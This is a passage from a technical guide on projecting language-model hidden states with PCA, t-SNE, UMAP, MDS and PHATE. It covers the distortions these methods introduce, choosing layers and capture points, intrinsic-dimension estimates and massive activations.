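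The program starts from small random positions and improves them step by step. Two points attract each other when their p is larger than their q, and repel each other when it is smaller. During the first steps, early exaggeration multiplies every p by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and 12 is now standard. The extra attraction pulls groups into tight clumps with space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another before the p values return to normal. The final layout is a local minimum, and different starting positions can lead to a different layout.

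### How UMAP places the points

UMAP, short for Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, comes from McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*. It first finds the k nearest neighbours of every state and ignores all other pairs. Each neighbour receives a weight

w(j|i) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ k. With three neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17, which add up to log₂ 3 = 1.58. Distances of 20, 30 and 40 would give the same weights, and so would 102, 103 and 104. If a pair has weight u in one direction and v in the other, its final weight is u + v − uv.

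UMAP gives every state's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. This follows from an assumption, stated in the documentation for the standard software, umap-learn, that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, or manifold. Where states are sparse, UMAP in effect scales distances down, so differences in density largely disappear from the plot.

On the plane, the similarity of two points at distance d is

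q = 1/(1 + a·d^(2b))

with a = 1.58 and b = 0.89 by default. UMAP takes a pair from the neighbour graph, moves its two points together, then draws a few random points (five by default) and pushes one member of the pair away from them. Repeating this lowers a cross-entropy, which penalises linked pairs that are far apart and unlinked pairs that are close. Because it doesn't need a sum over all pairs, each step is cheap.

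Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, used the MNIST handwritten digits to separate the effects of attraction and repulsion. When they lowered b to 0.4 in the repulsion alone, the familiar clusters became tighter. Lowering it in the attraction alone split some clusters and revealed new structure inside others. Closed-topped 4s, which look more like 9s, now lay between open-topped 4s and 9s. Islam and Fleischer warn that extra clusters could be either real variety or over-fragmentation, and readers cannot tell which from the plot alone.

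UMAP pulls neighbouring points together more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes its clusters more compact. According to de Bodt and colleagues, this difference matters more than how the two methods weight neighbours. In their plots of Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised subtopics such as individual countries.

### Settings that change a UMAP plot

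UMAP's number of neighbours, `n_neighbors`, defaults to 15 according to umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*. Smaller values bring out smaller groups. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried every value from 3 to 12 for each model and layer and kept the one with the best trustworthiness, a score that falls when a plot puts points together that were not neighbours in the data. This is sensible for a single plot but makes layers harder to compare, since two plots may differ only because they use different settings.

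UMAP's min_dist setting (0.1 by default) changes a and b to control how tightly points can pack. It has less influence than its name suggests. When Islam and Fleischer reduced it to 0.0001 on MNIST, the clusters hardly became more compact.

The choice of distance matters more for hidden states. The Euclidean distance from (1, 0) is 9 to (10, 0) and 1.41 to (0, 1), so (0, 1) is the nearer neighbour. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 0 to (10, 0) and 1 to (0, 1), so (10, 0) is nearer. Ning and colleagues use cosine distance on the grounds that models probably represent features as directions. Cosine distance also prevents a few very long vectors from dominating. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), which plots the vocabulary vectors of small English–Spanish models, uses it too, with 30 neighbours.

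Cosine distance depends on where the origin is. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of about 0.02. Once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted, they point in opposite directions and their cosine distance is 2. Their Euclidean distance is 2 before and after centring. If a slice of hidden states shares a large offset, a researcher who uses cosine distance should therefore report whether the states were centred first.

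UMAP's layout also depends on the starting positions. Islam and Fleischer ran UMAP on MNIST 100 times from random positions and 100 times from a PCA layout, then rotated, mirrored, shifted and scaled the results to match as closely as possible. The average remaining difference was 0.78 with random starts and 0.13 with PCA starts. With random starts, clusters kept their shapes but moved between runs, because neighbours that start far apart barely attract each other. By default, umap-learn starts from eigenvectors of the neighbour graph, which also makes runs more alike. A repeatable arrangement of clusters may therefore partly reflect the starting layout.

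UMAP can add new states to a finished plot by placing them according to their neighbours in the data it was fitted on. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) notes that scikit-learn's t-SNE can't add new states. Some other t-SNE implementations can.

### Which features of a plot can be read

t-SNE and UMAP plots are designed to show which points are near each other. As with the cell data described earlier, this nearness is more reliable for groups than for individual pairs. If states with the same label sit together in a plot made without using the labels, that is good evidence that they tend to be neighbours in the model's hidden space.

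*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) relies on PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots of hidden states from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model given the same problems in several languages. The states clustered by language in the layers near the input and output and mixed in the middle layers. Agreement between the methods strengthens this finding, since a gap in a PCA plot also exists in the original data, and mixing in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is harder to explain by the loss of a direction that separates the languages. The paper also concludes that the middle layers encode more universal meaning, but this needs more evidence. States from different languages could group by topic in the plots even if a linear probe could still easily identify the language.

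The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning, because rotating the plot doesn't change the distances between points or the similarities computed from them. De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving out tick marks and labels such as "t-SNE 1".

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE plot doesn't show how spread out it is in the original space. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows two clusters that come out about the same size, even though one is ten times as spread out as the other in the original data. This happens because t-SNE sets a separate Gaussian width σ for each point, which shrinks sparse clusters and enlarges dense ones.

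Gaps between clusters are just as unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this arrangement well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did so. They also plotted 500 points of noise in 100 dimensions, which seemed to form dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2.

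Methods that preserve neighbourhoods may place a point that lies between two groups inside one of them. In the plots of human genomes by de Bodt and colleagues, people with ancestry from two continents could appear inside a single cluster, whereas PCA placed them between the groups. A hidden state partway between two languages or topics could be misplaced in the same way, making a gradual transition look like a clean split.

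These limits make it hard to compare separate plots, for example of successive layers. Aligned UMAP is meant to make this easier by penalising large movements of points from one plot to the next. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B, a language model, doing sums. Up to layer 23, the states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model had just written, with ten smaller clusters inside each. In the last layers the plot appears torn into fragments. The paper identifies the tearing as an artefact of the penalty, which holds points near their old clusters while the real shape changes.

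### Metric MDS and PHATE

Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) tries to preserve all distances, large and small. In its simplest form it moves the points to minimise

Σ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

Metric MDS, unlike classical MDS, is not limited to a linear projection. In the comparisons by de Bodt and colleagues, MDS and PCA preserved large-scale distances best, and t-SNE preserved neighbours best. But when all the distances in the data are nearly equal, a plane cannot reproduce them, and MDS tends to produce a shapeless disc, as it did with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

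PHATE (2019) suits data that change gradually or branch. It builds a neighbour graph and computes, for each point, the probability that a random walk of a fixed number of steps ends at each other point. It takes logarithms of these probabilities, measures how much they differ between points, and passes the resulting distances to metric MDS. On cells sampled during 120 days of development, PHATE showed a continuous progression, while t-SNE and UMAP emphasised separate clusters. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, which probably have no such progression, the PHATE plot was harder to interpret than the t-SNE and UMAP plots.

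### Identical plots from different data

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that you cannot infer the strength of a clustering from a t-SNE plot. The paper measures strength with the silhouette score, which is the average over all points of (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

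In the earlier example, B and C were at squared distances 1 and 4 from state A. Adding 100 to both gives 101 and 104. This multiplies every exponential in the affinity formula by exp(−100/(2σ²)), which cancels between numerator and denominator. A's affinities are still 0.82 and 0.18, its perplexity is still 1.6, and t-SNE solves the same optimisation problem. But the distances have grown from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20. If B stands for A's own cluster and C for another, A's silhouette score has dropped from 0.5 to 0.015.

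An easy way to build such data is to give each state an extra dimension of its own, in which its value is √50 and every other state's value is 0. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two states.

Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has "impostors", which are datasets with the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They built an impostor for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

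Any two plots that t-SNE can produce from n points can also come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In the paper's example with 200 equally distant points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different plots. Reducing the data with PCA first breaks the exact invariance, but datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar plots in the paper's tests.

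Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained in the PCA plot. In high dimensions, most points are closer to the mean than to one another. If each dimension has variance 1, the squared distance between two points from the same cluster is about 4,000, while the squared distance from each point to the cluster's centre is only about 2,000. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, and t-SNE assigns it much of their affinity.

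Real text data were less fragile. For 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by 1,024-dimensional vectors from a language model, it took 220 such points to halve the plot's silhouette score. Still, researchers who want to mark the average hidden state on a t-SNE plot should add it after fitting.

A t-SNE plot cannot show an extreme outlier as far from the other points as it really is. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the gap between one point and the rest of the plot is at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice they seldom saw a ratio above 0.2. Each of the n points has a total affinity of at least 1/(2n) to the others, which pulls even the most remote point towards some of them. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced this minimum because an outlier's position would otherwise hardly affect the fit. In a sample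 of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. t-SNE could likewise mix a hidden state with massive activations in with the others.

UMAP shares some of these problems. Its plot of the blood-cell impostor kept the same clusters but moved them, and it was as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points. Adding one point disrupted the plot less than in t-SNE, though adding several could change the clusters' shapes. The partial resemblance to t-SNE makes sense because UMAP subtracts the nearest neighbour's distance. Its weights would therefore stay the same if a constant were added to plain distances, but change somewhat if the constant were added to squared distances.

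### The case for t-SNE

Other proofs support t-SNE. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that the points of well-separated clusters contract together during early exaggeration. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proved that the clusters also end up apart from one another, for a broad class of data that includes well-separated Gaussian clouds. These results are compatible with those of Bergam and colleagues, because t-SNE will show strong clusters when the data have them but can also show them when the clusters in the data are weak.

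Li and Mossel point out that the proofs assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas practitioners use 12, and that the proofs cover only the early phase. They prove that, for equidistant points, the layout with the lowest KL divergence puts every point in the same place. For many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with one fixed σ, that layout puts nearly all of them in a tiny region. Useful plots of such data may therefore depend on the program stopping at a local minimum. In their experiments with a sphere cut into two caps, t-SNE mostly separated the caps but lost the neighbourhoods within each.

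A better argument for t-SNE is that the invariance that allows impostors is often useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. This added amount can swamp the differences that MDS tries to reproduce, but it largely cancels in t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this, and their plots of two clusters look much the same whether the data have 250 dimensions or 4,000. In a related result on MNIST, van der Maaten and Hinton found that giving each digit the label of its nearest neighbour gave an error rate of 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two t-SNE coordinates.

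Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a cluster. An impostor dataset gives the same plot as the original and keeps every distance in the same order, so each state has the same nearest neighbours in both. The plot is therefore right about both datasets when it shows whether French sentences have mostly French neighbours. But it could be badly wrong about whether French and English are far apart in one of them, and only a calculation in the full space, such as the silhouette score, can settle that. This defence of the plot is weakest for data that are nearly equidistant, because a 1% change in the distances can then change which states are neighbours.

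### Outliers in UMAP plots of LLaMa

Ning and colleagues used UMAP to plot attention and MLP outputs. They fitted it on 100,000 states and plotted a separate 500,000, so that the separation between the two kinds of output could not come from overfitting. Over repeated runs, the GPT-2 plots were very stable. In LLaMa, attention and MLP outputs also separated every time, but in three of the six runs shown, a few distant outliers squeezed everything else into a small area.

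Vector length did not cause the outliers, since cosine distance ignores it. The shortest state had length 0.87, against a median of 5.73, so the outliers were not near-zero vectors with arbitrary directions either. Ning and colleagues examined the first 15 texts of one run by hand and found outliers in two. One text had a single outlier among its 90,068 states, the MLP output of block 20 at a full stop in a recipe. The other had 137, all from the attention output of block 19, at tokens made of table-drawing characters such as a vertical bar. The same tokens also occurred elsewhere without producing outliers.

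The full stop and the vertical bars nearly overlapped in the plot, even though the full stop's state was almost perpendicular to that of one of the bars (their cosine similarity was about 0.08, compared with about 0.9 among the bars). One possible reason is that UMAP places a new state beside its nearest fitted neighbours, however far away they are, so two unusual states can land next to the same fitted outlier. This cannot be the only reason, because outliers were about as common when Ning and colleagues plotted the fitted states themselves.

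More data made the problem worse. With 500,000 states in the fit set, nearly every run had extreme outliers. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few particular states may trigger them, but doubt that there could be hundreds, since a sample of 100,000 would then rarely miss them all. But if only 40 of the 5.8 million states were triggers, a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them about half the time, and a random sample of 500,000 only about 3% of the time. This fits what they observed, though it doesn't identify the triggers. A full day of adjusting settings did not remove the outliers.

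The separation between attention and MLP outputs is still credible despite these problems, partly because PCA also shows it. Seeing it repeatedly in UMAP plots alone would be weaker evidence, since UMAP can produce the same false pattern more than once.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether a claim is about distances and directions or about membership of a group.

| Question | Method | Reason |
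|---|---|---|
| Are two known groups far apart, and in which direction? | PCA or an axis chosen with labels | Distances and axes have a fixed meaning |
| Which of many topics or token types group together? | t-SNE or UMAP | Two linear axes can rarely separate dozens of groups |
| Did a change to the model move its states? | PCA, fitted once | The same formula applies before and after |
| Are some states extreme? | PCA, with the length of the part it drops | t-SNE hides outliers, and UMAP can place unrelated ones together |
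| Do states change gradually or branch? | PCA, then PHATE | t-SNE and UMAP can break a continuum into clusters |

PCA is the better first plot in most cases. It has few settings, it gives the same result every time, and its explained variance shows how much of the variation the plot leaves out. If the first two components explain only a few per cent of the variance, as with the Wikipedia paragraphs, groups may exist even if the PCA plot shows none, and a neighbour-based plot is worth making.

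Ning and colleagues used both PCA and UMAP to examine how attention and MLP outputs split into groups. They used only PCA for the curves that token positions trace, because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes.

If a neighbour-based plot suggests groups, the next step is to look for them in the full hidden states, because clustering the plotted points would treat the plot's distortions as data. *ibUMAP* (2026), which presents a faster version of UMAP, notes that clusters found in the plotted points can also change from run to run, even when the overall layout stays similar. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), a study of models that reason in hidden states instead of words, uses t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE for its pictures but computes every measurement from the original vectors.

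## Which layers to project, and where in a block to record them

A transformer block computes several vectors for each token, and a plot can look quite different depending on which of them a researcher records.

### The six capture points

Ning and colleagues record six vectors per block. The table below shows them for the three-dimensional token from the first section, which enters the block at (1.0, 0.2, −0.5). The norm here is RMSNorm, the one in LLaMa, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. (LLaMa then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which the example leaves out.)

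| Point | Vector | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalised input to attention | (1.52, 0.30, −0.76) |
| 2 | Attention output before addition | (0.3, 0.0, 0.1) |
| 3 | Residual stream after attention | (1.3, 0.2, −0.4) |
| 4 | Normalised input to the MLP | (1.64, 0.25, −0.50) |
| 5 | MLP output before addition | (−0.1, 0.5, 0.0) |
| 6 | Residual stream after the MLP | (1.2, 0.7, −0.4) |

Points 3 and 6 contain everything that the embedding and all components so far have added. Points 2 and 5 each contain only what one component adds. Points 1 and 4 are the inputs to attention and the MLP, so they suit questions about what a component can use. These inputs are harder to compare across blocks because each norm has its own learned weights.

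Studies and software also differ in how they number layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) records the residual stream just before each norm in Llama 3.1 8B, which gives 64 capture points for 32 blocks. The first point is the embedding, and the last comes before the final MLP adds its output. The Hugging Face Transformers library counts the embeddings as layer 0 and, for GPT-2 and Llama, returns the last state only after the final norm. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) leaves the last layer out of most of its graphs because that norm changes the states so much. A label such as "block 11, after the MLP, before the final norm" is clumsy but lets another researcher record the same states.

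### Attention and MLP outputs

The separation between attention and MLP outputs mentioned earlier appears at points 2 and 5 in the middle blocks of GPT-2 and LLaMa. Ning and colleagues fitted PCA to all of these outputs except the initial token's and averaged over texts before plotting. Each dot is one component's average output at one token position.

Projecting the residual stream alone would probably not have shown the separation between attention and MLP outputs. Suppose every attention component adds (1, 0) and every MLP adds (0, 1). Their outputs form two distinct points, but a stream that starts at (0, 0) moves through (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. States recorded after attention and after the MLP alternate along one diagonal because both contain the outputs of all earlier components. After 20 blocks, the stream is about 28 units from its start, but the two states within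 a block are still only 1 unit apart.

Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B are similar. Fernando and Guitchounts correlated each dimension's values at successive capture points over 1,000 texts and found correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. In their PCA plot, the attention and MLP steps trace only slightly offset paths. A researcher who has stored the stream at points 3 and 6 can still recover the component outputs by subtraction. For example, the MLP's output is (1.2, 0.7, −0.4) − (1.3, 0.2, −0.4) = (−0.1, 0.5, 0.0).

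A component that adds nearly the same vector for every text would have its own region in the plot, and averaging over texts preserves this constant part. The separation therefore does not show that attention and MLPs perform different functions. One way to check whether the constant part explains the separation would be to subtract each component's average output and plot again.

Where in a block the states are recorded can also change a measured trend. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of a set of hidden states. The entropy is low when a few directions hold most of the total squared length. For the tokens of a single text, it dips in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of open language models. The dip is mild in the components' outputs and becomes marked only after they are added to the residual stream. Skean and colleagues conclude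 that residual connections filter information. They may be right, but the entropy would also fall if a few tokens' states became very long, even if the others lost no information. Ning and colleagues found that the initial token's state in GPT-2 and LLaMa is very long in the middle layers and much shorter at both ends of the network, which would produce a dip in the same place.

### Why late layers dominate a shared plot

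Other tokens' states grow too, though never as much. Ning and colleagues found that their average length increases gradually through both models, jumps in the last block and drops at the final norm. Schulte and Rügamer saw similar growth in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The average cosine similarity between prompts stayed around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia across layers, so the cloud of states mostly expands outward.

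Variance grows with the square of length. If a plot pools equal numbers of states from three layers with lengths 10, 30 and 90 but otherwise the same shape, the layers contribute variance in the ratio 100 : 900 : 8,100. The last layer supplies 89% of the total and the first 1%. PC1 and PC2 then mostly describe the last layer, and the first layer appears as a small clump even if it contains clear groups. Scaling the states to unit length avoids this but also removes the growth in length across layers from the plot, so a graph of average length by layer should accompany it.

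This imbalance can affect measurements as well as plots. Fernando and Guitchounts fitted one PCA to all 64 capture points, and describe no rescaling. They then measured how much of each layer's variance the first 100 components explain, and concluded that variance is spread over more dimensions in early layers. But components that mainly fit the late layers would explain the early ones badly even if the early layers' variance lay in equally few dimensions. Fitting a separate PCA to each layer would show whether the early layers' variance is in fact more spread out.

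### Separate, shared and aligned projections

There are three common ways to plot several layers with PCA.

| Fit | What a reader can compare | What the plots can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate PCA for each layer | Groups and distances within a layer | Movement between layers, since axes can flip, swap or change meaning |
| One shared PCA | Positions and movement across layers | Groups in layers with little variance, or along directions that few layers use |
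| Separate PCA, then rotation | Changes in the arrangement of the points | Real rotations in the model |

The rotation method is called orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Let Y₁ and Y₂ hold the centred plot coordinates of the same tokens at two layers, one row per token. The method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖Y₂R − Y₁‖²

The orthogonal matrix R that best aligns Y₂ with Y₁ in the least-squares sense is R = UVᵀ, where Y₂ᵀY₁ = UΣVᵀ is a singular value decomposition. Because R is orthogonal, distances within each plot stay the same.

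Suppose three tokens are at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the plot of layer 5, and at (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) in the plot of layer 6. A quarter turn makes the two plots identical. PCA may have swapped its axes between the fits because two eigenvalues were nearly equal, or the model may actually have moved these distinctions into other dimensions. The aligned plots look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a shared projection or a comparison of the full hidden states. Rotation also can't recover a distinction that lies along PC2 at layer 5 but PC3 at layer 6, because the layer 6 plot omits PC3.

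For most purposes, the best starting point is a shared PCA of unit-length states, plus separate fits to find groups that the shared axes miss.

### LayerFlow: linked views of each layer

*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that places one scatterplot per layer side by side and joins each token's points with a line. The tool offers PCA, UMAP and Aligned UMAP (which penalises movement between plots), and can show two methods at once. In three case studies, a computational linguist used it to see how BERT represents words with several meanings. The examples had up to 150 points per layer.

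For "cell", PC1 separated mobile phones from the other senses. PC2 separated biological cells from prison cells in layers 2, 4 and 5. Layer 3 is missing from this list, but if each layer has its own PCA, the distinction may have dropped to PC3 there, so BERT did not necessarily lose it and then recover it.

The tool can also draw a line from each point to its nearest neighbour in the full space. For "strike", these lines showed that PCA had put many neighbours in different clusters, while Aligned UMAP mostly kept neighbours together in its three clusters. For "post", Aligned UMAP was less reliable than PCA. It drew distinct clusters in the early layers, although nearly all the states there were very similar by full-space distance, and the lines connected points in different clusters.

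LayerFlow's quality scores compare a token's cluster in the full space with an equal number of its closest points in the plot. When clusters are small, a low false positive rate is weak evidence that the plot is accurate. For example, if a plot has 150 tokens and 3 of a token's 10 closest points are wrong, the false negative rate is about 30%, but the false positive rate is only about 2% because it divides the 3 errors by the roughly 140 tokens outside the cluster. The scores also depend on the clustering. For "cell", they flagged a plot in which the linguist could see three separate senses, because the clustering step had merged those senses.

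LayerFlow shifts clusters vertically until they no longer overlap, which keeps the lines readable. Sevastjanova and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts global distances. When the shift is on, a cluster may appear to move up or down between layers without having moved in the model.

### Choosing by question or by stage

The last blocks suit questions about next-token prediction, and earlier blocks suit questions about how a model combines words into phrases. In LayerFlow's plots, for instance, the middle layers of BERT group occurrences of "active" by whether the word comes before a noun or after a verb.

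Ning and colleagues wanted blocks that build up features in a shared space. They drew on earlier research in which the first blocks turn tokens into concepts, the middle blocks tolerate deletion and reordering, and the last blocks refine the output. But they found no clear method for setting the boundaries between these groups and call their own choice "somewhat arbitrary". Repeating the plot with each boundary moved by a block or two would show whether the result depends on that choice.

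### Choosing by probe accuracy

A more direct approach is to train a probe at every layer and plot the hidden states from a layer where the probe predicts the labels well on held-out data. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 24 blocks. The model played a game in which it pressed buttons to find which of four was biased towards red. They averaged the states of the last five reasoning tokens in each round and trained linear probes to predict the model's choice from these averages. In five-fold cross-validation over 50 games per reasoning level, the probes explained more than 80% of the variance, peaking in the early to middle layers.

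They then ran PCA at layer 1, near the peak, and plotted a game in which the evidence shifted from button C to button A. The path moved from the region for C to the region for A with high reasoning effort, but stayed near C with low effort. The plot covers one game, and Guiomar and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

Layer 1 is an odd place to look for a decision, because its states may have changed little since the embedding. The last few reasoning tokens may name the chosen button, and a probe could read the letter from their states. A probe trained at one reasoning level scored near zero at the other, which counts against this explanation because a simple code for the letter might be expected to transfer. Different wording at the two levels could still explain the failure. An accurate probe shows that the information is present at a layer, but the model may not have worked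 it out there.

Skean and colleagues made a larger comparison, using every layer of several models to produce vectors for 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and judging whether sentences have similar meanings. At least one middle layer outperformed the last layer on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around mid-depth.

The claim that an earlier layer beats the last on nearly every task is weak evidence by itself, because if all layers of a 24-layer model were equally good and differed only by noise, the last would come first in only 1 task out of 24. Noise also inflates the size of the gain, since the best of 23 noisy scores exceeds a typical one by about 1.9 standard deviations. But noise is unlikely to explain a 16% gain averaged over 32 tasks, or a peak near mid-depth in several architectures. So the last layer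 is probably a poor default for tasks like these, which score one vector per text. The best layer for single tokens may be different. The middle isn't always best either, since accuracy kept rising towards the last layer in four of the five image models tested.

### Choosing by intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points, however many dimensions surround it. A curved sheet in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2. In d dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows like rᵈ, so if a state's 20th neighbour is ρ times as far away as its 10th, then 2 = ρᵈ and

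d = ln 2 / ln ρ

A ratio of 1.41 gives 2 dimensions and a ratio of 1.035 gives 20. The usual estimators combine ratios like these across all the states.

The estimates of intrinsic dimension are far below the width of the models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) mostly finds values between 5 and 38. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses the last token of each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages, in five batches of 10,000. The estimate peaked in the middle layers of every model tested, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak in later layers.

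Other measures give the opposite shape. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, computed the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², from the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. For the eigenvalues 8, 4 and 2 from the PCA example, the ratio is 196/84 = 2.3, so the variance is spread over a little more than two dimensions. The ratio dips in the middle layers of all eight models they tested, like the entropy in Skean and colleagues' Pythia model.

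These studies may conflict because they use different tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues pool many tokens, and Skean and colleagues use all the tokens of a text, whereas the studies that find a peak use only the last token of each passage. Schulte and Rügamer computed an eigenvalue entropy from last tokens alone and found that it rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, much like their estimates of intrinsic dimension. A pooled set can also include initial tokens with massive activations. If these raise the eigenvalue of 8 to 800, the participation ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.0, even though the other eigenvalues stay the same.

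Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates don't measure intrinsic dimension at all. Each layer can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, so it can't raise the true dimension of its input, yet the estimates rise in early layers. Schulte and Rügamer attribute this rise to distances between neighbours growing by similar amounts, whether the neighbours are near or far. If two neighbours of a point move from distances of 1 and 1.2 to 5 and 5.2, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.04, and the formula above gives 18 dimensions instead of 4.

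Their theorem fits language models less well than it first appears, because the last token's state at one layer depends on the states of all earlier tokens at the layer below, as well as its own. If 10,000 passages end in the same word, their last tokens share one embedding, a single point with dimension 0 (ignoring position vectors like GPT-2's). Attention then brings in the different contexts and the states spread out, so the dimension of these last-token states could rise without contradicting the theorem. Schulte and Rügamer also point out that a finite set of possible texts has dimension 0 at every layer. That is correct, but it mostly shows that the strict definition of dimension is of little use here. Their suggestion to report how variance is spread alongside any dimension estimate is still sensible.

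The choice of words in the dataset can also affect the measured dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B when the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind and 400 contexts per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

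They explain this by counting neighbours. If 10,000 states contain n different words, each word has m = 10,000/n states. The k neighbours used in an estimate can all be the same word only if k is less than m. For k = 128, this limit falls at about 78 different words. Near this number, the estimate starts low in the early layers and rises to the high values by the last layers. In samples with many different words, the share of neighbours that are the same word also falls with depth, from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4. A rise in the estimate across layers can therefore partly reflect which words the researcher sampled. Similar caution applies to *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 20 neighbours and up to 30 tokens from each of 50 answers to maths problems, so many neighbours could come from the same answer.

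Intrinsic dimension is therefore a poor guide to which layer to plot. An estimate of 20 indicates that a two-dimensional plot will lose a lot of information, but a layer with a lower estimate may be easier to plot without being more relevant to the question.

### Why the clearest layer is a biased choice

The safest option is to show the same plot for every layer. A grid of 32 small plots fits on a page and lets a reader see whether a pattern builds up gradually or appears in only one layer.

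A researcher who looks through the grid of plots and publishes only the clearest one risks reporting a chance pattern. If there is no real pattern and a test for separation gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm across 32 independent layers is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the true figure is lower, but trying six capture points and several projection settings raises it again.

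Choosing the layer with the highest separation score exaggerates the pattern even when it is real. If the true score is 0.10 at every layer and each measurement has an independent error of about 0.05, the best of 32 layers will score around 0.20.

Holding out half of the data removes this bias. The researcher keeps all tokens from one text in the same half, because they resemble one another, and uses the first half to choose the layer, the capture point, the settings and any axes that depend on labels. The researcher then plots the second half with those choices fixed and reports its score, even if it is low. In the example, that score would be around 0.10. Guiomar and colleagues could have picked their layer using half of the games and drawn the path from one of the others.

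The held-out score applies only to the chosen layer. To claim that the pattern is strongest there, the researcher needs the scores of all layers on the held-out half of the texts. If there are too few texts to split, the researcher can choose the layer in advance, for example from a probe that someone else trained on different data.

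## Tokens and dimensions with extreme values

A PCA plot of hidden states from a middle layer often shows one tight clump and a few points very far from it. The distant points are usually tokens with massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced at most four massive values per layer, out of about 40,000, and they were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533.

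### Why the first token

In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break also has them. In Mistral 7B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

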